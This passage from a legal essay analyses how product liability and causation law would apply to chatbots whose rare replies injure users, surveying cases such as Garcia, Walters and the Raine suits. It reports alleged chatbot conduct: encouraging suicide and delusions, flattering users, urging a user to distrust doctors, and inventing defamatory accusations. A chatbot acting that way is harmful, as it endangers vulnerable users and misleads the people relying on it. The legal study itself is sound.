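*A v National Blood Authority* (2001) applied this test to a rare danger that the supplier could not detect. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known that about 1% to 3% of donated blood was infected, but for some of the period in question they had no way to screen for the infected bags. Mr Justice Burton held that these bags were defective because the public had not been told of the risk and was entitled to expect clean blood. It made no difference that the blood service could not have avoided the infections.

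The blood service also relied on a defence for dangers that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Burton held that this defence covers only unknown kinds of danger. Once a supplier knows that some units are infected, it bears the risk even if it can't tell which ones. A chatbot developer is in a similar position, since it knows that some replies will be harmful but not which ones. But most people know chatbots make mistakes, so they may be entitled to expect less of a chatbot than of donated blood.

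Later English judges have moved away from Burton's approach. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), both about artificial hips, the High Court held that judges may consider the product's benefits and whether the maker could have avoided the risk. The maker won both cases. An English court today would therefore probably consider whether a safer chatbot was feasible.

In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice went further than Burton in one respect, holding that when products in the same series have a potential defect, a judge may treat each of them as defective. A manufacturer had found that a seal in some of its pacemakers could gradually deteriorate and make the battery run out early. Patients had their pacemakers replaced, and German health insurers sued for the cost. Nobody had shown that the pacemakers removed from these patients were faulty, but pacemakers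 of this type were 17 to 20 times as likely to fail as normal ones. The court stressed the patients' vulnerability and the devices' "abnormal potential for damage".

The reasoning fits language models well, because every copy of a model version has the same weights and therefore the same potential to fail. A person injured by a flawed version wouldn't have to show that their copy was unusual. Uninjured users would usually have no claim, since the developer can replace a model without surgery. The court took a similar view of a defibrillator with a faulty switch in the same case. The maker had recommended turning the switch off, and the court left the German judges to decide whether replacing the defibrillator had been necessary.

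The ruling sets no threshold for how much worse than normal a product has to be. Replies that encouraged emotional reliance were about 2.5 times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, a far smaller difference than for the pacemakers. The ruling also does not address what happens if every company's model is equally dangerous, so that a high failure rate is normal.

### A bad bottle or a risky vaccine?

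In the United States, an injured user would argue that the harmful reply was a manufacturing defect, like the bad bottle, while the developer would call it a risk of the model's design, like the danger from Wyeth's vaccine.

The user's lawyer could first argue that the reply departed from the model's intended design. Developers publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, and none of these includes encouraging suicide. The lawyer could add that people use a model's replies rather than its weights, and that only this reply in a million differed from what the developer intended. Traynor's reasons also apply, because the developer can insure against these injuries and study their causes much more easily than the victim can.

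The developer would answer that it supplied exactly the model it had designed. The weights and the random method of choosing each word were as its engineers intended, and every other user faced the same probabilities. Suppose a company makes million-sided dice, each with one dangerous face. A die that lands on that face was still made as designed, so if the dice are too dangerous to sell, the fault is in the design they all share.

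The developer has the better argument under current US law. A product's design is the means of achieving a goal, and a description of how the product should behave only states that goal. Ford did not want its Pintos to catch fire in low-speed collisions, but that didn't make the position of their fuel tanks a manufacturing defect. If every unwanted result counted as a departure from the intended design, almost no defects would be classed as design defects.

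Some chatbot failures resemble manufacturing defects because users receive something different from what the company designed. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration on some of its servers had occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. If a similar fault switched off a suicide safeguard on one server in 1,000, a user injured as a result would have a good claim for a manufacturing defect, however careful the company had been.

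Whether harmful replies are classified as manufacturing defects or design risks decides whether any failure rate is acceptable. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 1.2 billion users, about 33 injuries a year remained after the developer had retrained the model, and no further safeguard was worth its cost. If harmful replies were manufacturing defects, the developer would owe damages for all 33. At $10 million per injury, damages would total about $330 million a year, or 28 cents per user. If they were design risks, the developer would probably owe nothing, as long as it had given adequate warnings. It would have good reason to retrain the model either way, but the classification would determine whether all its customers shared the cost of the remaining injuries or the victims bore it.

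The Ninth Circuit recognised in *Davis* that some people think companies should pay for all the harm their products cause, but considered that too big a change for a court to make. The judge in *Reyes* was more sympathetic, writing that because the number of vaccine-induced polio cases was predictable, there was a strong argument for making the manufacturer pay for them and recover the cost through its prices. This argument would apply equally to a chatbot whose developer can forecast the injuries it will cause.

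In a design case, a jury may misjudge whether the plaintiff's proposed alternative would be safer overall. In a Kansas case that Kitch describes, a jury awarded $10 million after the plaintiff's lawyer argued that the United States should have used killed-virus polio vaccine instead of live vaccine. Kitch suggests that this switch could have raised polio cases from about 30 a year to several thousand. The Kansas Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 1986. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide might likewise look safer to a jury, because the people it failed to help would not be in court.

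Some states also let a plaintiff prove a design defect by showing that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Few people expect a chatbot to encourage suicide, so a developer could be held liable in those states without evidence of a better model, even if its product does well under the Restatement's test.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The new EU directive (2024/2853) replaces the 1985 rules for products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Chatbots already on the market by then stay under the old rules unless the developer substantially modifies them. Developers release new models every few months, so the new rules should soon cover most chatbots in use.

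The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on the developer's own servers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and a company can't exclude this liability in its terms of service.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable uses, any ability to keep learning after release and its intended users' needs. A product isn't defective just because a better one exists. The directive sets no acceptable failure rate and applies the same test to a faulty bottle and a risky vaccine. Claimants need not identify a safer design, although evidence of one would help.

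The directive's preamble says a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would be a weak defence. It also follows *Boston Scientific* in letting judges treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective.

The new rules also make defects easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which for a chatbot might include its failure rates and test results. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that one is likely. The company can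 rebut any of these presumptions.

A claimant would probably call encouragement of suicide an obvious malfunction. The developer could reply that a rare bad answer is a known limitation of a model that is working normally. That argument would be awkward, because the developer would be admitting that it knew of the danger.

The directive keeps the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, though member states may limit it. The defence has to hold for as long as the developer controls the product, not only on the day of release. A one-in-a-million failure that no existing test can find before release may become discoverable within a few weeks, when the developer has tens of billions of real messages to search. If a court also followed Burton's reading, the developer couldn't use the defence at all for a kind of failure it already knew about.

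A developer might do better by arguing that the harm came from information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

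A wrong drug dose from a chatbot is quite similar to the newspaper's advice. The user could reply that a journalist wrote the newspaper's advice, whereas the chatbot's came from software, which is now a product. The user seems to have the better argument, because chatbots mainly produce text, and a directive that covered chatbots but not their text would protect few of their users. The developer's argument is weaker still when a chatbot encourages a user's delusions for weeks, because the harm then comes from the system's behavior rather than one wrong fact.

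## How can one victim prove that a statistical failure caused the injury?

A plaintiff who proves that a model was defective, or that its developer was careless, must still prove that the defect or carelessness caused the injury. The usual test is whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's wrong. The plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%, so a plaintiff ordinarily recovers full damages at 51% and nothing at 49%.

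Causation is easy to prove after most accidents. If a ladder's rung snaps and the man standing on it falls, he clearly would not have fallen otherwise. But suicide and psychosis were common long before chatbots, so a developer can argue that the user would have come to harm whatever the model replied.

In a negligence case, courts compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had acted as it should have, not if the product had never existed. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, borrows an example from Kahan in which a stadium needs a 10-foot fence and the owner builds a 9-foot one. The owner is liable only for balls that cross between 9 and 10 feet, because a proper fence wouldn't have stopped the higher ones.

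Suppose a reasonable system would miss 10% of suicidal users, and a developer carelessly installs one that misses 20%. If the better system catches everyone the worse one does, it would still have missed half of the users the worse one missed. A family that knows only that the system missed their son can show a 50% chance that a proper one would have caught him. That isn't enough to prove causation, and he might have refused help even if the system had caught him.

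### From relative risk to a probability

When nothing else distinguishes one injured person from another, lawyers can estimate the probability of causation from group data. Let *b* be the background rate of the injury and *r* the rate among people who experienced the failure. The relative risk, *RR*, is *r*/*b*. Of the *r* injuries, *b* would have happened anyway, so the share that the failure caused is:

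(*r* − *b*)/*r* = (*RR* − 1)/*RR*

*Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (Sridharan, 2025) quotes the Texas Supreme Court's explanation of how group statistics can show the probable cause of one person's disease, from *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), a case about a morning-sickness drug. Suppose six in 1,000 people get a disease without taking a drug, and nine in 1,000 get it after taking the drug. The relative risk is 1.5, and the drug caused three of the nine cases, or 33%, so any one patient's disease probably had another cause. If 18 in 1,000 got the disease after taking the drug, the relative risk would be 3, and the drug would have caused 12 of the 18 cases, or 67%. The probability that the drug caused a given patient's disease passes 50% when the relative risk passes 2.

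Many courts therefore look for a relative risk above 2, but they disagree about how strictly to require it. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of a manual for US judges, report that some treat it as a threshold and others as one piece of evidence. A federal court in New Jersey called a relative risk of 2 "not so much a password to a finding of causation" as something to weigh with the rest. (The manual has had a new edition since 2025, but its epidemiology chapter carries over much of the old one, according to Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026).)

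In the earlier invented example, people who received a bad reply suffered 18 injuries a week that would have happened anyway and 1.8 that the failures caused, so the relative risk is 1.1 and the probability of causation is 9%. Even if everyone agreed on these figures, none of the 94 people the failures injured each year could win with statistics alone.

### General and specific causation

In toxic exposure cases, courts divide causation into two questions. General causation is whether the substance can cause this kind of injury, and specific causation is whether it injured this plaintiff. In Sridharan's example, whether a mosquito bite can cause a seizure is a question of general causation, and whether a bite caused this particular seizure is a question of specific causation.

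Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, addresses only the first question. Green and colleagues write that applying group results to one person is beyond the limits of the science, and that courts do it because they have to decide the case. To apply them, an expert lists the known causes of the injury and tries to rule them out for the plaintiff. Suppose that genes account for half of the background cases of a disease, and tests show that the plaintiff doesn't have those genes. Of nine cases per 1,000, three come from the drug, three from genes and three from other causes. Ruling out genes leaves three cases from the drug and three from other causes, so any relative risk above 1.5 would be enough for this plaintiff.

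This method is harder to apply when the victim is a suicidal chatbot user. The main competing causes, such as depression or an earlier suicide attempt, are often why the person was talking to the chatbot about suicide, so the expert can't rule them out.

The formula can also give the wrong answer for three reasons that matter for chatbots:

- **Unequal risk.** A relative risk of 1.5 could mean a fivefold risk for a tenth of users and a 1.1-fold risk for the rest. If background rates are equal, the probability of causation is 80% for someone in the first group and 9% for everyone else. A plaintiff who can show that she belonged to the vulnerable tenth has a strong case, even though the average suggests a weak one.
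- **Earlier harm.** If a bad reply makes people harm themselves in March who would otherwise have done so in October, a study that counts injuries per year will find no increase. The reply still caused the earlier injury, although damages may be lower.
- **Causes that work together.** Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, but together they multiply it by 50 or more. Without the asbestos, a smoker's risk would fall from 50 to 10, so asbestos was a but-for cause of 80% of these cancers. By the same calculation, smoking was a but-for cause of 90%. The figures add up to more than 100% because most of the cancers needed both.

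A developer therefore can't win just by showing that something else was also necessary. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians thought the chatbot was one of several interacting factors in the patient's deterioration, but not the primary cause of the psychosis. Even a medically minor factor can legally be a but-for cause if the patient would have stayed well enough without it.

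### Why bare statistics trouble courts

A bus injures Sal, who can't tell which company it belonged to. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town and the Grey Bus Company runs the rest. The probability that a blue bus hit Sal is well above 50%, yet most people think it would be wrong to make Blue Bus pay on this evidence. The example is based on a 1945 case in which a Massachusetts court rejected the claim.

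Philosophers have offered several explanations. One is that market share isn't sensitive to the truth. If a grey bus had hit Sal, Blue Bus would still run 80% of the buses, whereas an honest eyewitness would probably have said that the bus was grey. Another is that market share has no causal connection to the accident. A third is that a wrong verdict based on market share would need no special explanation, whereas a witness's mistake would. A practical objection is that if market share decided every case, Blue Bus would pay for all the unexplained accidents and Grey Bus would have less reason to drive carefully.

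Sridharan points out that these objections apply equally to toxic exposure cases, where courts often accept statistics. For example, a relative risk of 3 is the same whether or not the exposure caused this plaintiff's cancer.

Ross's *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* defends the courts that accept bare statistical evidence. A rule against such evidence protects defendants from paying for harm they didn't cause, but also guarantees that some victims will never be compensated. The rule is worst when better evidence can never exist. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not show which employer's fibres had caused it. The House of Lords held each employer liable for materially increasing the risk, because any injustice to the employers was "heavily outweighed by the injustice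 of denying redress to a victim".

### What a transcript can prove

A chatbot user's family usually has much better evidence than Sal did, because the transcript identifies the model and records its output. Plaintiffs in toxic exposure cases often lack such a record. The women who sued over DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy about 30 years earlier, generally couldn't tell which company had made the pills.

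The transcript can't show what the person would have done after a better reply, but it may contain strong clues. If a man writes that he is seeing a doctor on Friday, the chatbot tells him that doctors can't be trusted, and he then writes that he has cancelled the appointment, the chatbot's reply probably made a difference. The transcript may also help the developer if the man had described a fixed plan to hurt himself before the first bad reply.

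*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, going back three months. The chatbot had given her false information about someone's feelings for her, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. When she reached hospital, she had delusions of grandeur and was hearing voices. But she also had a fever, a racing heart and a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia, and doctors investigated physical causes. The messages are strong evidence of what she read, but a court would still need medical evidence to decide what made her ill.

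It may also be unclear which reply to blame. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper on chatbot safety, argues that risk tends to build over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. If the plaintiff blames only the last reply, the developer can say the user was already determined to act by then. If the plaintiff blames the model's general tendency to agree with delusions, the court has to imagine how the whole conversation would have gone without it, including what the user would have written.

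An expert could help prove part of causation by giving the same conversation to a safer model and recording its replies. That would show what the user might have read instead, which is more than most plaintiffs can offer, but it can't show how the user would have acted after reading it.

### Fewer deaths in total, but some new ones

A chatbot could lower the total number of suicides and still cause some. Suppose 1,000 people in a large group would die by suicide in a year without the chatbot. If it persuades 100 of them to get help that saves their lives, but its bad replies cause 20 deaths among people who would otherwise have lived, the total falls to 920.

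The relative risk is now 0.92, and the formula gives a probability of about −9%, which is meaningless. The true share of deaths that the chatbot caused is 20 in 920, or about 2%. Green and colleagues warn that the formula assumes the product doesn't protect some of the people in the study. The fact that the chatbot saved 100 people doesn't show that the 20 deaths had a different cause.

A rise in total suicides doesn't prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. If the chatbot saved 20 people and caused 100 deaths, the total would rise from 1,000 to 1,080, but about 91% of those 1,080 deaths would have happened without it. National suicide totals also change for many other reasons. A more useful study would compare people who received bad replies with similar people who received good ones.

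### Studies of chatbots and psychosis

The largest clinical study cited here, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), doesn't make that comparison. The researchers searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for AI-related words in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder, then read the matches. Chatbot use appeared to have made psychosis worse in 28 patients, or 0.013% of the 215,712.

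Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use was neutral, such as looking up recipes. This suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified symptoms in 18 patients and had set off new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. If they are right, most of these patients could at best claim for the worsening of their illness, not for the whole illness.

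The 0.013% is a poor estimate of the true rate. A doctor who never asked about chatbots would have recorded nothing, and a doctor who had read about "AI psychosis" might have blamed the chatbot too readily. The study covered only one hospital system. It also has no rate for patients who didn't use chatbots, so it can't give a relative risk. Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues connect this with that model's tendency to flatter users, but far more people were also using chatbots by then.

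*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports from people who already believed that a chatbot had harmed somebody. It set out to describe early warning signs and did not try to determine how common the harm was or whether chatbots caused it. Chung and colleagues reviewed 36 cases from the media and found that severe outcomes were disproportionately common among adolescents, according to a summary in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*. Journalists are more likely to report severe cases, especially those involving children, so this may not be true of users in general.

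There is evidence of benefits too. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) cites users who said chatbots had reduced their suicidal thoughts, and also reports of suicide and delusions. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, concludes that the evidence on psychosis can suggest how chatbots might do harm but can't establish that they cause or worsen psychosis. A plaintiff who relied only on these studies would have trouble proving general causation, let alone a relative risk above 2.

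Developers could produce better evidence. Researchers can't ethically expose people to a harmful reply on purpose, but similar users sometimes get different replies because language models choose words partly at random. A gradual release also gives some users a new model while others keep the old one. If the developer chose at random who got the new model first and could link both groups to medical records, comparing the groups would be almost as good as a clinical trial.

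### Paying for a lost chance

Some courts avoid the 50% rule by treating the lost chance of a better outcome as the injury. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), doctors in Washington state failed to diagnose a man's lung cancer promptly, which reduced his chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died anyway, but the Washington Supreme Court let the case go to a jury. Many states that accept this approach would award 14% of the full damages. The House of Lords rejected a similar claim in *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

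A suicidal user's family could argue that a good reply would have given him, say, a 30% chance of getting help and surviving. But most US courts that accept lost-chance claims limit them to medical malpractice, where the patient went to a professional to improve those chances. A chatbot developer would say it never took on that role.

### Damages in proportion to probability

A broader reform would make every defendant pay the plaintiff's damages multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused the injury. The table compares this with the ordinary rule for a $1 million injury when statistics are the only evidence.

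| Relative risk | Probability of causation | Ordinary rule | Proportional damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | Nothing | $91,000 |
| 1.5 | 33% | Nothing | $333,000 |
| 2 | 50% | Nothing | $500,000 |
| 3 | 67% | $1 million | $667,000 |

California did something similar in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), one of the DES cases, by making each manufacturer liable according to its share of the market. But the unknown in that case was which company had made the pills. With a chatbot, the company is known, and the rival explanation is usually the user's own illness or circumstances. This is closer to *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), which Cassels and Jones discuss in *Rethinking Ends and Means in Mass Tort*. A premature baby developed an eye condition that could have come from careless treatment or from several innocent causes, and the House of Lords refused to hold the health authority liable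 without proof that carelessness was the cause. According to Green and colleagues, US courts had not adopted proportional damages in toxic exposure cases as of 2011.

Fischer (1993), in *Proportional Liability*, argues that awarding damages in proportion to the probability of causation would serve the aims of tort law badly. Suppose five people exposed to a chemical spill develop a disease, and the probability that the spill caused it is 20% for each of them. Each has lost $100,000 and would receive $20,000 under this reform. On average, the spill caused one of the five cases, and that person gets $80,000 too little, while the other four each get $20,000 for harm the defendant didn't cause. Under the ordinary rule, nobody receives anything, which is the right result in four cases out of five.

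This is a serious objection if the aim is to decide each case correctly. But a rule that is right four times out of five can make all its errors in the company's favor. A company whose products always have a relative risk of 1.25 would cause a fifth of these injuries and never pay for any. Ross answers that courts should judge the rule across all the cases it governs. Paying nobody gives victims no justice, while proportional damages at least make the company pay for roughly the harm it caused.

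One of Fischer's objections is a "probability paradox". Someone carelessly leaves a land mine in a road, with an 80% chance of killing a motorist and causing a $1 million loss. The threat of liability gives that person a reason to spend up to $800,000 on removing it. If nine other people leave identical mines there, a death is almost certain, but the probability that any particular mine caused it is 10%, so each person has a reason to spend only $100,000. With 100 mines the figure falls to $10,000, so people have less reason to be careful as the road gets more dangerous.

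The economist Steven Shavell reaches the opposite conclusion in work that Ben-Shahar describes. Under the ordinary rule, a manufacturer that causes 40% of a type of injury would pay nothing. If it instead paid 40% of the damages in every case, its total payments would equal the total harm it caused.

For chatbots, Shavell's argument seems stronger when other causes only add to the number of injuries. Suppose bad replies cause five injuries per 10,000 failures, both in a group with five background injuries and in a more fragile group with 45. The developer pays 10 people half their damages in the first group and 50 people a tenth of theirs in the second, so it pays for five injuries in each. Fischer's paradox arises when one cause does the harm before another can, as when the first mine kills the motorist. It might apply to a user whom several chatbots were encouraging at once.

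Fischer also doubts that experts can measure the probabilities. In the litigation over Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military used in Vietnam, experts' estimates of the increase in risk ranged from 0% to 120%, which the formula would convert to a probability of causation between 0% and 55%. The ordinary rule needs a similar estimate, but only to decide whether the probability exceeds 50%, whereas proportional damages change with every percentage point. Experts could argue for years about a chatbot's share because the number of injuries per failure is so uncertain.

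Proportional damages would also reduce what a company pays when the probability is above 50%. Fischer thinks this could weaken deterrence overall. For chatbots, the effect on deterrence would depend on whether relative risks are usually above or below 2, and none of these studies shows which.

### Paying for risk, and public enforcement

A more radical proposal would let people sue for exposure to a risk, whether or not it harmed them. In the invented example, about 18,000 people a week receive a failing reply, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of a $10 million injury. Each person would be owed $1,000. Over a year this comes to $936 million, the same as full damages for the 94 people the failures injured.

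The developer would have the right incentive, but almost all the money would go to unharmed people, while each injured person would get $1,000. Fischer gives the analogy of a careless driver who narrowly misses nine pedestrians and hits a tenth. Most people would give the whole $50,000 to the pedestrian who was hit, not $5,000 to each of the ten. One version of the proposal would instead put the money into an insurance fund for people who are later injured, but someone would still have to decide whose injuries the fund covers.

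Public enforcement avoids the problem of individual proof because a regulator, or a state attorney general with suitable powers, can act on a failure rate without identifying anyone the failures injured. Ben-Shahar lists other advantages that economists have claimed for safety regulation: a government may have better information than the company, can act before anyone is hurt, and doesn't depend on victims knowing they have a claim.

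But fines normally go to the state, not to injured people. Fischer suggests that legislatures might create an administrative remedy for people who can't prove causation in court. The US vaccine compensation scheme presumes causation for certain injuries that follow soon after vaccination. A similar fund for chatbots could pay anyone injured shortly after a logged failure. At a relative risk of 1.1, it would pay about 1,030 people a year to compensate the 94 whom the failures had injured.

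## What have courts decided so far about harm from chatbots and AI agents?

Courts have decided very little so far. In the chatbot injury cases described here, judges have let some claims proceed, but no jury has reached a verdict, so most of what the public knows about these cases comes from unproven allegations. The clearest win for a developer came in a defamation case in which the plaintiff admitted he had suffered no loss.

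| Case | Complaint | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* (Florida) | A chatbot app contributed to a boy's suicide | Settled in January 2026, after a judge had let most claims proceed |
| *Walters* (Georgia) | ChatGPT invented an accusation against a radio host | OpenAI won in May 2025 without a trial |
| Starbuck's suit against Google | Google's AI made false statements about an activist | Google failed to get it dismissed in July 2026 |
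| *Raine* and other family suits (San Francisco) | ChatGPT encouraged suicide or delusions | Families still fighting in court in December 2026 |
| Soelberg estate's suit (federal court) | ChatGPT contributed to a murder and suicide | A judge let it continue beside a similar state case in April 2026 |
| *Joshi* (Florida) | ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting | OpenAI asked for dismissal in September 2026 |
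| Tumbler Ridge suits (San Francisco) | OpenAI failed to report a future gunman | Filed in April 2026 |
| Eight states' suits | OpenAI misled consumers about safety | Filed in October 2026 |
| California's suit | OpenAI tested dangerous agents carelessly | Filed in November 2026 |

### *Garcia*: a chatbot app as a product

In April 2023, when he was 14, Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he was addicted within a couple of months and felt he had fallen in love with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the character and killed himself.

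Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing power and later licensed the model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims proceed. As on any motion to dismiss, the judge assumed her allegations were true, so the ruling means only that Garcia could win if she proved them.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. US courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. In one earlier case, a mother lost after claiming that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. The *Garcia* judge therefore separated the app's design from what its characters wrote. Garcia had complained that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering.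 The judge held that the app was a product for those of her claims that arose from defects like these "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

This distinction is hard to apply to a failure rate. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, and a sentence that encourages suicide looks like expression. But a model's tendency to write such a sentence once in a million conversations comes from its training, which is a design choice, even though the words do the harm. Plaintiffs can get around this problem by using the judge's reasoning that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", which they could apply to any missing safeguard.

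The defendants also argued that the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech protected the chatbot's output. The judge let them rely on their users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech.

On the negligence claim, the defendants argued that they had no duty to prevent a suicide. In Florida this duty usually depends on having custody of the person, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that the defendants did not have custody of her son. The judge instead applied a broader Florida rule, under which anyone who creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk" to others, and can control that risk, owes them a duty. Garcia had alleged that Google employees warned that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, and that Google had refused to release an earlier model the founders built there, citing its safety policies. The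 judge concluded that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk.

A general danger that the defendants knew about was enough to establish a duty, so Garcia did not need to show how many users the app harmed, or how often. The rate of harm would have become important later, when a jury considered whether the defendants had been careless.

No jury decided the lawsuit against Character AI. In July 2025 the judge refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and the parties settled six months later. Other courts can disagree with the ruling that let the lawsuit proceed, and the law professor Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

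### *Walters*: releasing a model that makes known mistakes

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the organisation's money. Riehl was suspicious from the start, and within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was made up. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

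Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, found no negligence by OpenAI, the ABA Journal reported. This is a stronger kind of ruling than the one in *Garcia* because she considered the evidence, not just the allegations.

Walters argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT while knowing it would invent facts. According to Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Cason replied that Walters had found no case in which a publisher was negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Such a rule would impose strict liability, because an AI developer would be liable for any false statement however hard it tried to prevent one. Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to avoid such errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not try to rebut this.

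Of these rulings, *Walters* comes closest to addressing whether a developer may release a model that it knows will sometimes fail. It is consistent with *Garcia*, where a known danger created a duty to take care, because such a danger can still create that duty, but under *Walters* the plaintiff must also show what precaution the developer left out. Cason based her reasoning on how hard OpenAI had tried to reduce errors and did not say how many errors would be too many.

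Developers should be careful about relying on *Walters* in an injury case. It is one trial judge's decision about defamation, where the plaintiff must show that a reader would have taken the statement as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he didn't believe what it told him. A 14-year-old in love with a chatbot is much less likely to doubt it. A family with a good expert would also contest the developer's main evidence, which the plaintiff in *Walters* failed to do.

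Goldman also warns that OpenAI is so large that it practically sets the industry standard. If a court measures reasonable care by what the industry does, OpenAI will nearly always meet the standard, and smaller companies may not. Judge Hand's opinion about the tugs without radios gives courts a reason to look beyond industry practice.

In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss a similar suit against Google by the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Walters also survived a motion to dismiss, but he lost his case more than a year later.

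### The families' suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that OpenAI could have identified and stopped the dangerous conversations because it already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. If true, that helps show that a safeguard was available and affordable.

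OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that the chatbot told Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which forbid users to bypass its safeguards.

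The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that the safeguard usually worked, and they make it harder to prove that one more good reply would have saved the boy. But each referral also suggests that the software had detected that he was in danger, so his parents can argue that OpenAI knew much more than the statistical fact that some users were at risk. OpenAI could answer that a program's automatic response is not the same as an employee knowing about him.

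Other families have made similar claims. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI so that one judge can handle their shared issues. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without properly testing how its tendency to agree with users would affect their mental health. In one of these suits, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law calls a user's death a foreseeable consequence of releasing inadequately tested products "at scale".

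OpenAI describes ChatGPT in these proceedings as "a software-based service", which would take it outside product liability law. According to National Law Review, there is also likely to be a dispute about alternative designs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that developers don't know precisely why a model produces one word rather than another, so a plaintiff can't point to a faulty line of code. The families can avoid this difficulty by proposing a safeguard outside the model, such as a system that ends a conversation or alerts a person.

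A related case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in 2025. Both estates have sued OpenAI. The company asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause the Soelberg estate's case because of the similar one in state court. The judge refused in April 2026 and, according to Courthouse News, accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame for the deaths.

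Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more lawsuits on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). One is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). Evidence like this suggests a pattern that built up gradually, which a failure rate per message would miss.

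### Two shootings

The plaintiff in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

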